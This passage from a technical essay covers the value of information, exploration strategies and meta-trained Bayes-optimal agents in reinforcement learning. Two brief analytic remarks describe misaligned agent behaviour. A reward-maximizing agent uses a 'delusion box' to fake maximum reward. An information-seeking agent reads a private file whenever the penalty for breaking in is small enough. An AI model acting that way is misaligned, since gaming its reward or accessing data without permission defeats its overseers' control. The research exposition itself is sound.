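*On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases where an agent's competitors may react to its experiments. For example, suppose the owner of the two arms notices when an agent checks the unknown one, and cuts the safe arm's payment to 0.2 for that agent. An agent that checks now earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is 0.06 less than it would have earned without checking. If it could check secretly, the answer would still be worth 0.15.

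The philosopher Wheeler describes a traditional Bayesian view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem hide a cost of learning. This fits the examples of the match and the owner who reacts, since the usual calculation works once it includes the used match or the lower payment. It fits less well when the problem is how the agent handles the information.

After a positive result from the 60% test, an agent that neglects its prior believes that the unknown arm is good with probability 0.6, when the correct figure is 0.39. It pulls the arm and loses 0.05 on average compared with never having seen the test. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) constructs decision problems in which a better signal leaves a non-Bayesian agent worse off, and *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) explains that such a problem exists for every non-Bayesian rule in a broad class. Skyrms adds that the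 agent must expect to use the information well. An agent that updates correctly but always picks the worst option would do better not to look.

An agent whose preferences don't fit expected utility may refuse free information even if it updates its beliefs perfectly. Suppose it prefers $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but also prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This is a version of the Allais paradox, and no expected-utility maximizer can have both preferences. Now give the agent an 11% chance of getting to choose between the sure million and the gamble. If it decides in advance, it picks the gamble, for an overall 10% chance of $5 million. If it first finds out whether it gets the choice, it will take the sure million when it does, for an overall 11% chance of $1 million. It prefers the 10% chance of $5 million, so it would rather commit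 to the gamble before finding out.

Skyrms describes another exception, based on Newcomb's problem. One box visibly contains $1,000, and a closed box contains $1 million if a fairly reliable test predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under evidential decision theory, the value of an act is the outcome one would expect on learning that one had chosen it, so the player should take only the closed box. But a player who looks inside first will take both boxes whatever is there, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. A player who follows this theory would therefore refuse a free look inside the closed box.

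In their most surprising counterexample, Ahmed and Salow keep the standard theory of choice and question what the agent learns. Someone who glances at an unmarked clock face with 60 positions learns where the hand is to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so a viewer who considers all three equally likely will bet on an even number and lose. If the hand is at an even position, the viewer will bet on an odd number and lose again. The argument depends on the contentious assumption that the viewer doesn't know exactly what evidence the glance has provided. A viewer who did know could work out that the hand is at 53, because no other position gives that evidence.

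An agent that maximizes expected return has, by definition, the preferences that Good's theorem assumes. The theorem may still not apply if the agent updates its beliefs incorrectly or if another agent reacts to its information gathering.

### When the agent has many rounds to play

An agent that knows from the start whether the unknown arm is good earns 0.65N on average over N rounds. The value of this knowledge depends on how well the agent could do without it.

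If the agent sees every payment, it can test the arm itself. For N of 3 or more, its best plan is to try the arm in the first round, which earns 0.65N − 0.35 on average. An answer from outside is worth 0.35 for any such N, because it only saves the agent from a 70% chance of wasting one pull that would have earned 0.5 on the safe arm.

Suppose instead that the agent sees no payments until it receives its total after the last round. It can still pull the unknown arm, but it learns nothing by doing so. Its best option is to play safe in every round and earn 0.5N, so the outside answer is now worth 0.15N.

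| Rounds | Value of the answer if the agent sees each payment | Value if it sees none until the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 150 |

In this game, the value of outside information grows without limit only when something prevents ordinary testing, in which case it rises with every round the agent expects to play. An agent that gets normal feedback has little reason to give up reward for a tip, even if it will be playing for years.

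Many cases fall in between. The corridor agent from the first section could see the value of its coins, but only after paying to push a button. If the agent in the two-arm game can pay c to see the result of one pull, the outside answer is worth the smaller of 0.15N and 0.35 + c. With c = 2, this value rises to 2.35 at about 16 rounds and then stays there, because the agent would do better to test an arm itself than to pay more for the answer.

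A test can also be too dangerous to use. If pulling a bad arm ended the whole game, trying the unknown arm would earn 0.3N on average, compared with 0.5N for playing safe, so the agent would never try it. The outside answer would again be worth 0.15N.

In practice a single test seldom settles the matter, but the total loss from not knowing the answer can still stay limited. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who offers a price to one customer after another and doesn't know which of two demand curves is correct. Each sale or refusal is only weak evidence. They show that under two fairly simple policies, the seller's expected shortfall against someone who knows the right curve stays below a fixed amount, no matter how many customers there are. Knowing the curve from the start therefore can't be worth more than that amount. When an arm's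 quality can take any value rather than one of two, the shortfall may keep rising with N, but good bandit methods make it rise more slowly than N, so the shortfall per round falls toward zero.

### Stopping while still wrong

An agent that follows the best possible policy may never find out the truth, even if it can go on testing forever. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who follows such a policy while choosing among a limited number of prices and discounting future profits. According to Harrison and colleagues' summary, this seller may never get complete information about demand, an outcome economists call incomplete learning.

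A small change to the two-arm game shows how it happens. Let a good arm pay 1 in only 80% of pulls, while a bad arm still never pays, and let the game go on forever with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If the agent believes that the arm is good with probability p, a pull gives up 0.5 − 0.8p in immediate reward. A success, which has probability 0.8p, proves that the arm is good, and the agent then earns 0.3 more than the safe arm in every later round. Pulling is worthwhile if

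0.8p × 0.3γ / (1 − γ) > 0.5 − 0.8p

which for γ = 0.9 means p > 0.169. The agent starts at 0.3, so it tries the arm. If the pull fails, its belief falls to 0.079, and it switches to the safe arm. The safe arm reveals nothing about the other one, so the agent's belief never changes again and it never goes back. With probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, the arm was good and the agent has given it up for good.

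The agent is right to stop after one failure, because another pull would lower its expected return by 0.27. A more patient agent abandons a good arm less often. With γ = 0.99, the threshold drops to about 0.02, so the agent stops only after two failures in a row and abandons a good arm 1.2% of the time. The chance stays above zero for any γ below 1, and Harrison and colleagues note that discounting is crucial to incomplete learning in this kind of model.

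An agent that has stopped testing an arm is still uncertain about it and could still benefit from information. At γ = 0.9 and a belief of 0.079 that the arm is good, a definite answer from outside would be worth 0.24, because a good arm would earn an extra 3 in total. The agent stopped only because its own tests would lose more reward than their information is worth. If it later had a way to get information that lost less reward, it would start looking again.

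An agent can also get stuck with an uncertain belief while it continues to act and observe. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. The two lines cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy in either case, so sales at that price give no evidence about which line is right. A seller who thinks only about the next sale, and gives the second line a probability of 2/3, will charge 1. The seller's belief then stays at 2/3 forever, with revenue of 0.50 per customer, when the best price would bring in 0.54 if the first line is right or 0.53 if the second is. The economist Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that prices can settle at an uninformative level even when the seller plans ahead optimally, if future profits are discounted.

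### What limits the search

A Bayes-optimal agent looks for information only if it could change a decision. If one action is best in every task the agent might face, no fact about the task is worth anything to it, however uncertain the agent is. The information must also be worth the reward the agent gives up to get it, and the agent won't use a source that requires giving up a lot of reward if one that requires less is good enough.

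The remaining horizon and the prior work together. In a game without feedback, perfect information about the unknown arm is worth

0.5N × min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the prior probability that the arm is good. The value per round is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it falls to zero as the agent becomes certain either way. As with testing the arm directly, a long horizon can make up for a small p: at p = 0.01, the answer is worth 0.005 in a single round but 50 over 10,000 rounds.

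None of these limits depends directly on whether the agent has permission to look. If a public file and a private one contain the same answer, they are equally valuable to the agent, so it will read whichever one reduces its reward less, counting any penalty for breaking in.

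## Seeking information as a means and as an end

A Bayes-optimal agent probes only when it expects the result to raise its later reward by more than the reward it gives up by probing. Researchers have also designed agents that explore for other reasons, and in many tasks all these agents behave alike. An agent that opens a kitchen cupboard might be looking for the pots, testing a guess or collecting a bonus for seeing something new. Researchers need cases in which the agents would act differently to tell them apart.

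### Thompson sampling

An agent using Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, explores by drawing one task at random from its belief and acting as if that were the real task. It then updates its belief and draws again. In a bandit, it draws a new task every round. For longer problems, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes a version that keeps each drawn task for a whole planning horizon.

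In the two-arm game, this agent has a 30% chance in each round of trying the unknown arm, until it does. Over 10 rounds it earns 5.82 on average, compared with 6.15 for the Bayes-optimal agent, which tries the arm immediately. Thompson sampling also does not account for how many rounds are left. In a one-round game it still pulls the unknown arm 30% of the time, and earns 0.44 on average, compared with 0.5 from the safe arm.

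Thompson sampling does much worse when one action does nothing except reveal the answer. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and the agent can use a round to read a sign that identifies the good arm. With ten or more rounds, the Bayes-optimal agent reads the sign and loses one round. A Thompson-sampling agent never reads it, because whichever arm it guesses is good, the best action under that guess is to pull that arm. It tries one arm after another and wastes 4.5 rounds on average.

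In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested a similar case in a grid world. Four colored buses lead to four possible goals, in an arrangement that changes from task to task, and touching a map reveals where each bus goes. The agent has one episode to explore before the episode that counts. An agent using Thompson sampling guesses an arrangement and rides the bus that should lead to the goal, so it doesn't go to the map. Liu and colleagues calculated that its return would be below the optimum even if it had the correct belief and played perfectly for each guess, so more training wouldn't solve the problem.

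Thompson sampling remains popular partly because the agent plans for one task at a time instead of all of them, which takes less computation. Aslanides and colleagues compared it with an approximately Bayes-optimal agent in a maze with a hidden reward dispenser. The Thompson-sampling agent walked to the tile where it guessed the dispenser was and waited there, while the other agent kept moving and ruled out tiles as it went. The Thompson-sampling agent collected less reward, although the gap narrowed when both had the same computing time.

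### Bonuses and the noise problem

Another way to make an agent explore is to add a bonus to the reward from the task:

r = r_task + β × r_bonus

Here β sets the weight of the bonus. Designers have tried many kinds of bonus, and the differences between them are clearest when the agent observes a source of pure noise.

| Bonus | What earns it | At a source of pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Observations that differ from what the agent's model predicted | Never fades |
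| Novelty | States the agent has seldom or never seen | Can persist, because each random image looks new |
| Information gain | A fall in the uncertainty of the agent's belief | Fades to zero |
| Learning progress | An improvement in the model's predictions | Fades to zero |

A bonus for prediction error can trap an agent in front of random noise, and the usual example is a television that shows static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) explains the problem by distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and can be reduced by observing, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and can't. If a screen turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the agent already knows this, its best prediction is 0.5. Its squared error is then 0.25 every time, so a prediction-error bonus would keep it watching forever. Its information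 gain is zero, because its belief doesn't change. In the two-arm game, by contrast, the first pull of the unknown arm yields 0.88 bits of information, and later pulls yield none.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that information-gain bonuses shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about the dynamics and rewards. Calculating information gain takes a lot of computation when the observations are images, so Hou and colleagues use learning progress, which takes less. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the error would have been before the first network's latest update. The bonus is the difference between that estimate and the actual error. If watching the static doesn't improve the predictions, the bonus disappears.

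One test of a learning-progress bonus used a simulated car in a valley, with and without an extra control that froze the car and filled its sensors with random numbers. An agent with the bonus visited 77% of the possible states without the extra control and 67% with it. For one method based on prediction error, coverage fell from 91% to 13%. Several other methods explored more than learning progress when there was no noise, so its advantage in this test was resistance to noise.

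Even a bonus that ignores noise can reward useless knowledge. Liu and colleagues added gray buses, which never help the agent reach a goal, to their grid world. An agent with a bonus for learning the dynamics has a reason to ride them and see where they go, but a Bayes-optimal agent does not. Their method, DREAM, first learns which features of a task matter for reward. It then gives a bonus only for information about those features, minus a small penalty for each step. The DREAM agent learned not to ride the gray buses.

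Caron and colleagues point out that a bonus changes the reward function, so a lasting bonus can make the final policy suboptimal for the task. Designers can let the bonus fade or apply it only during meta-training.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, removed the task reward altogether and proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Such an agent still has a prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and plans ahead. Only its utility function is different. Let

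ξ(h) = Σ_θ b(θ) P(h | θ)

be the probability that the agent's prior gives to a history of observations h, given its actions. Aslanides and colleagues list three versions of the agent:

- The Shannon agent maximizes −log ξ(h), so it seeks improbable observations.
- The Square agent maximizes −ξ(h), with much the same effect.
- The KL agent, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, maximizes the fall in the entropy of its belief, which is its information gain.

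In a world without randomness, an observation can surprise the agent only if the agent is unsure which world it is in. Seeking surprise and seeking information are then equivalent, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes for the Shannon and KL agents. In a world with randomness, the two differ. A tile that displays one of 1,024 symbols at random gives the Shannon agent 10 bits of surprise at every look but teaches it nothing. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

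Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced the KL agent to fix this. They showed that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids inescapable traps, which would limit what it could learn later. In a demonstration from *AIXIjs* (2017), a noisy tile next to the starting point stopped the Shannon and Square agents from exploring, while the KL agent ignored it.

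The KL agent does not seek reward either. In one of the mazes that Aslanides and colleagues built, it soon found the reward dispenser, moved on and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440. In another test, the agents knew everything except where the dispenser was. Once the Shannon and Square agents found it, they stayed there, because its random rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. An observer could easily have mistaken them for successful reward-seekers. The KL agent had nothing left to learn after finding the dispenser, so it wandered at random.

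In the two-arm game, the KL agent pulls the unknown arm once and is then indifferent between the arms, even if that arm turns out to be good. If it chooses at random from then on, it earns 3.9 over 10 rounds, less than the 5 it would have earned by never pulling the unknown arm.

Indifference to reward removes one way for an agent to go wrong. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers agents that can use a "delusion box" to alter their own observations. A reward-maximizing agent can use it to give itself maximum reward. The knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as intended, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up. The possibility of death does make it more cautious.

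### Agents that must explore forever

Some theorists require more of an agent than a high average return over its prior. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually act as well as possible in whatever environment it is in. In the strong form of the definition,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 in every computable environment. Here h is the history so far, V^π(h) is the return the agent can expect from now on, and V*(h) is the best return that any policy could expect from now on. The weak form requires only that the average gap over time goes to zero. Both forms judge the agent from its present position, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing better is possible inside the trap.

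In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue that this requirement is dangerous. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever.

They first show that, to be asymptotically optimal, the agent must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps coming back. Suppose it tries some course of action only nine times, though it keeps getting the chance to try again. Imagine a second environment that is the same except that a tenth try brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it acts the same way in both and never gets that reward in the second. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal.

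Suppose one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time it is tried. The chance of surviving *m* tries is at most (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. Since the tries never end, the agent is certain to be destroyed unless destruction at some point becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of access incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself. This half of the conclusion depends more on interpretation, since, as they acknowledge, nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself.

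One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test this repeatedly.

Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal when its hypotheses include every computable environment. Every action, even reading a sign, is then best under some hypothesis, so the agent eventually tries them all. Its tests become rarer but never stop. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other.

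Cohen and colleagues suggest a more modest goal. Their agent, Mentee, lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. Its safety while exploring depends on the mentor's judgment.

### Dogmatic priors

A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in general. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has a 50% chance of always giving 0, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the beginning, when there is a 25% chance that it already gives 1. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 is about 99%, and another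 try isn't worth the lost reward. The agent then misses the higher reward if it begins at step 200. This is another case of incomplete learning, and Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

That agent had evidence, but a prior can also prevent exploration from the start. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical Bayes-optimal agent whose prior includes every computable environment. They proved that for any computable policy, however bad, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as its expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above a small threshold ε.

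They call this a dogmatic prior. It gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The world without this punishment gets a weight of only ε/(1 + ε), so the expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. While the agent follows the policy, both worlds produce the same observations, so its belief in the punishment never changes.

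The two-arm game can show the same effect. Suppose the agent also thinks there is a probability *d* that pulling the unknown arm stops all payments for good. Trying the arm then earns

(1 − d)(0.65N − 0.35)

compared with 0.5N for playing safe. Over 10 rounds, the agent won't try the arm if *d* is above 0.19. If *d* is above 0.23, it won't try the arm however long the game is. Previously, a long enough game could justify testing an arm that was 99% likely to be bad. Here it can't, because the possible loss also grows with the length of the game.

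Avoiding an unfamiliar arm is the right choice if the arm is dangerous enough. But an agent meta-trained on tasks where pulling unfamiliar arms often ended the game could keep avoiding them in tasks where they are harmless.

Leike and Hutter note that dogmatic priors don't have this effect in ergodic MDPs if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists Pareto optimality, a standard guarantee for Bayesian agents, among their good properties. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that among all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that never explores, because for each policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes other policies.

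### What ends the search

Suppose the two-arm game also includes 1,000 sealed boxes. Each contains a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, independent of the arms, and opening a box reduces the reward by 0.1. The Bayes-optimal agent opens none of them. The KL agent opens them all, because each contains one bit of information and the agent ignores the total loss of 100 in reward. An agent with an information bonus of β per bit opens all of them if β is above 0.1 and none if β is below 0.1.

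The KL agent does run out of boxes. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the agent's information gain must eventually end. When this happens depends on how much there is to know, and in a large world the agent may keep exploring long after it has learned what the task requires. To stop earlier, it needs an added limit, such as DREAM's penalty for each step or a bonus that fades.

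The Bayes-optimal agent needs no added limit, because it gathers information only as long as doing so increases its expected reward. But if each box held a clue that raised the agent's later reward by more than 0.1, it too would open all 1,000.

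## Why training on many hidden tasks should produce Bayes-optimal agents

In meta-training, the RL algorithm adjusts the weights only to raise the return and never explicitly applies Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network with memory, if trained to the optimum, will still act as if it held a belief about its task and updated that belief correctly. It will also probe exactly as much as is optimal under the Bellman equation over beliefs.

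### From sampled trials to Bayes' rule

A Bayes-optimal policy π maximizes the expected return

J(π) = Σ_θ b(θ) E[G | θ, π]

where b(θ) is the probability of task θ and G is the return over the whole trial. Nobody has to calculate this sum. If the program draws M tasks at random and the agent plays one trial on each, the average return

(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_M) / M

is an estimate of J(π), and it becomes more accurate as M grows. A policy that maximizes this average over enough trials therefore comes close to maximizing the expected return itself. The identity of the task appears nowhere in the average, so the program never has to reveal it.

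The network chooses its actions from its history alone, so it must respond in the same way to all trials with the same history. Suppose that the unknown arm is good in 30% of trials, and that a good arm pays in half of its pulls while a bad arm never pays. In 1,000 trials where the network tries the arm, about 300 have a good arm, and about 150 of those pay on the first pull. The other 850 trials give the network the same history, and about 150 of them have a good arm. This proportion, about 0.18, matches the probability that Bayes' rule gives after one failed pull. As in BAMCP's simulations, sorting the trials by history gives the right proportions without explicitly applying the rule. In training, each new observation therefore follows a given history with its posterior predictive probability.

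This works because the network chooses the actions in its own training trials. It can't see the task, so its choices contain no evidence about the task beyond what it has already observed. An expert who knew the task would pull the unknown arm only when it was good, so a pull in a record of the expert's play would reveal that the arm was good.

The network has to pick the same action in all 850 trials that began with a failed pull. The best action has the highest average return across those trials, and that average weights each task by its posterior probability. The return includes later rounds, so it counts whatever the agent gains from what it learns. The best policy with memory is therefore the Bayes-optimal one.

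Such a network doesn't need to store a belief as a list of probabilities. It needs a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to future choices. For a coin with an unknown bias, two counts are enough, as they were for Bellman and Kalaba's disturbances. If all biases are equally likely at first, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(heads + 1) / (heads + tails + 2)

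Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict such coins, using 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. They did not explicitly train it to count, but when they plotted its memory in two dimensions, the points formed a grid much like the one the two counts would produce.

### Learning from reward or from an expert

Choosing actions is harder to learn than predicting coins, because the network's policy affects which histories it sees. If it never tries the unknown arm, it gets no practice at using the result. Ortega and colleagues describe a training method that starts with random actions. The network estimates the return from each action, and as training continues, it chooses the action with the highest estimate more often. The gradual change gives it time to try options that look bad before it settles on a policy.

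What the network learns also depends on the training signal. A designer who knows the right action for every task could train the network to predict that action instead of maximizing return. Ortega and colleagues show that this produces Thompson sampling. In the two-arm game, an expert who knows the task pulls the unknown arm in 30% of trials, so a perfect imitator that has not yet seen any evidence pulls it with probability 0.3. Like other Thompson-sampling agents, the imitator also ignores signs and maps, because the expert never needs them.

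### Tests against known solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 families of tasks with known solutions. In ten families, the network predicted random observations, such as coin tosses or draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits, some with rewards of 0 or 1 and others with rewards drawn from a bell curve. Each trial lasted 20 steps and used newly drawn hidden parameters. For each family, the team trained ten LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a common type of recurrent network) from different random starting weights.

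In the bandit tasks, the networks learned to maximize reward with a discount factor of 0.95, and they earned almost the same reward as agents that always pulled the arm with the highest Gittins index. In the prediction tasks, the networks' probabilities were almost identical to the Bayesian ones. Networks that started out differently also converged on the Bayes-optimal behavior during training.

The bandit comparison is inexact because the Gittins index is optimal for a game with no fixed end, and here the game ended after 20 steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, about 36% of the total weight would fall on rewards after step 20. The benchmark was therefore a very good strategy, but not necessarily the best one for these trials. Mikulik and colleagues also compared rewards instead of individual choices, because several policies can be equally good. However, two agents can earn similar rewards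 while exploring somewhat differently.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, address the second problem by searching for histories on which candidate strategies disagree, which ordinary play may seldom reach. They then compare the trained model's choices on those histories with each strategy's. This comparison identifies only the closest candidate, and the network may compute its choices in a different way internally.

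### Looking inside the network

To find out whether the networks also worked like Bayesian agents internally, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. They treated each agent as a machine with an internal state that changes with every input. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a way to translate every state of N into a state of M such that:

- after any input, the translated states still correspond, and
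- corresponding states produce the same output.

Both agents received the same histories, and a smaller network was trained to translate between their internal states. The agents were then compared by how closely the translated states matched the real ones and whether the outputs stayed the same after translation.

Translating the trained network's memory into a Bayesian agent's state worked very well, but the reverse translation often produced the wrong output, probably because the network's memory contains more information than it needs. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same evidence about a coin, so they lead to the same Bayesian state. The network may still store them differently, since merging them would not improve its performance in training. One Bayesian state then corresponds to several memory states, and no single translation is right for all of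 them.

The state comparison is weak evidence, because untrained networks often did about as well on it. A large random network tends to give each history its own memory state, so a translator can work out the correct belief from that state even though the network doesn't use that belief. Comparing outputs is a better test. The team could also check only a sample of histories, and for the bandits these came from the trained network's own play.

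The effect of order on memory also turned out to matter for transformers, the networks behind large language models. Transformers look back over the whole sequence of past inputs. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers trained to predict the best action in bandit tasks, which should lead to Thompson sampling. They tested for two properties that any such sampler must have. Shuffling a bandit's history shouldn't change the sampler's action probabilities. If the sampler simulates its own future, its average action probabilities there should equal its present ones, because new evidence leaves a Bayesian belief unchanged on average.

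The transformers consistently failed the shuffling test. The versions that could also predict rewards, which the second test requires, failed that test too. These failures occurred even where the models' performance closely tracked that of Thompson sampling. Changing the design so that order couldn't matter didn't remove the violations. These models learned from expert answers, so the result doesn't directly test training on return, but it shows that a close match in performance is poor evidence of exact Bayesian updating.

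### What the argument assumes

The theory says that a trained agent will be Bayes-optimal if four things are true:

- The training tasks represent the tasks the agent will meet, in the right proportions.
- The agent's memory can hold the necessary evidence.
- Training finds the best policy.
- The return covers the whole trial.

Mikulik and colleagues chose simple tasks that came close to satisfying all four. Larger systems may not.

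#### The training tasks as a prior

The agent's prior comes from how often it met each task in training, regardless of what its designers believe. Suppose an agent learns the ten-round game with a 30% chance that the unknown arm is good, and then plays where the chance is 5%. It still tries the arm, because doing so was optimal for the distribution it trained on, and earns about 4.78 on average instead of the 5 it would earn by playing safe.

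A small sample of tasks can have the same effect. If the designers draw ten tasks once and reuse them throughout training, there is a 2.8% chance that the arm is good in none of them, and the agent would then learn never to try it.

The argument also assumes that the training distribution can produce the true task. It doesn't cover an arm that gives a reward on every second pull if no arm in training did so. Trained networks may still perform well on such tasks. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarizes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often stayed close to standard Bayesian methods when the test data differed from the training data. But these results are specific to particular networks and datasets, and they don't follow from the theory.

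Meta-learning can arise in ordinary training, even if designers haven't set up separate trials. Ortega and colleagues consider a predictor with a finite memory that learns from one endless stream of data. Some memory state must keep recurring, and the stretches between its occurrences work like trials, with the state of the source at the start of each stretch as the hidden task. In such training, it is hard to control what the network learns to infer.

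#### Enough memory

In the two-arm game, the agent only has to remember whether it has tried the unknown arm, what happened, and how many rounds are left. Other tasks require it to remember more. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with networks that saw only a window of recent steps, performance fell sharply if the window was short. Extending the window to the whole trial almost closed the gap with the LSTM in some tasks, but in others performance stopped improving before it caught up.

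*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares several kinds of network on prediction tasks that make different demands on memory. One task reveals a hidden one-to-one matching between 20 symbols, one pair at a time. In another, the network must keep updating its belief about a hidden state that changes over time. In a third, the network sees a list of pairs and must then give the partner of one item. For the first two tasks, the table gives the average difference, in bits, between the network's uncertainty and the correct Bayesian uncertainty.

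| Network | Hidden matching | Changing hidden state | Recall from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% correct |
| Mamba, a newer recurrent design | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% correct |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% correct |
| Plain network without recurrence or attention | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

The LSTM did well where a fixed summary was enough, as in a simple bandit. It failed where the summary had to change with the hidden state or where the network had to look up an item by its content. The plain network received the whole history and still failed, so access to the evidence isn't sufficient. None of these networks chose what to observe, but an agent that can't use evidence properly will also misjudge the value of a probe.

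As *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes, meta-RL researchers have increasingly turned to transformers, which can look back at every earlier action, observation and reward. Wu and colleagues proved that a transformer can come arbitrarily close to any learning procedure in a broad class, for any fixed number of steps. If its action probabilities are within ε of the procedure's at every point, its expected return differs by at most

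B × H × ε

where B is the highest possible return and H is the number of steps. With a return of at most 1, 20 steps and an ε of 0.001, the difference can't exceed 0.02. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them.

#### Finding the best policy

Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the optimum. Whether it does depends on the network, the optimizer and the tasks, and an agent can easily get stuck with a policy that never probes the task.

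Training sometimes fails to find the Bayesian solution even when there are no actions to choose. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) gave transformers examples of a hidden function on 16 numbers. Half the time the function was a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around at 16. Otherwise it was a random one-to-one matching. The network had to infer both the kind of function and the function itself. Three examples that fit the same rotation should raise the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 0.995, because a random matching would rarely fit one by chance.

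A transformer that saw ordinary numbers learned this fairly well, with an average error of 0.12 bits. When each sequence used new symbols for the numbers and included a key to their order, the error was 1.28 bits, even though the network had all the information it needed. Making the network up to 112 times larger didn't help. It could learn to read the key but not to combine it with arithmetic. With a different rule, under which applying the function twice returns the original symbol, the transformer came within 0.01 bits of the correct uncertainty even with changing symbols.

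Dalal and colleagues also tested leading large language models on the task. These models behaved in a roughly Bayesian way, but their uncertainty was about 55 times further from the correct values than that of a small network trained for the task. That figure is approximate because the researchers couldn't see the large models' full probabilities. Together, the 2025 and 2026 results show that training can produce almost exact Bayesian inference in transformers, but whether it does depends on details the theory leaves out, such as how the designers label the inputs.

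### Which episodes count

An agent trained on the return from each episode separately has no reason to gather information for later episodes, even if its memory carries over. In the two-arm game, where each round is an episode, it would always pull the safe arm.

Designers can also score the agent on only the last episode. For example, *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes a transformer that explores a bandit for a fixed number of steps and then has to name the best arm. The rewards it gets while exploring are only observations, so pulling bad arms doesn't lower its score.

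The difference is clearest when one pull may not reveal whether the unknown arm is good, as in the earlier version of the game where a good arm pays in only 80% of pulls. If all ten rounds count, the Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown arm once and gives up if the pull fails. If only the last round counts, the best policy is to keep trying the arm during the first nine rounds until it pays. When the arm is bad, this second agent earns 0.5 over the whole trial, compared with 4.5 for the first. However, the second agent almost never gives up on a good arm, while the first does so in 6% of trials.

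Counting only the final result doesn't have to make information free. In the task that Wu and colleagues designed, the agent calls tools to learn about a hidden target and then gives an answer. It scores

δ^C if the answer is right, and 0 otherwise

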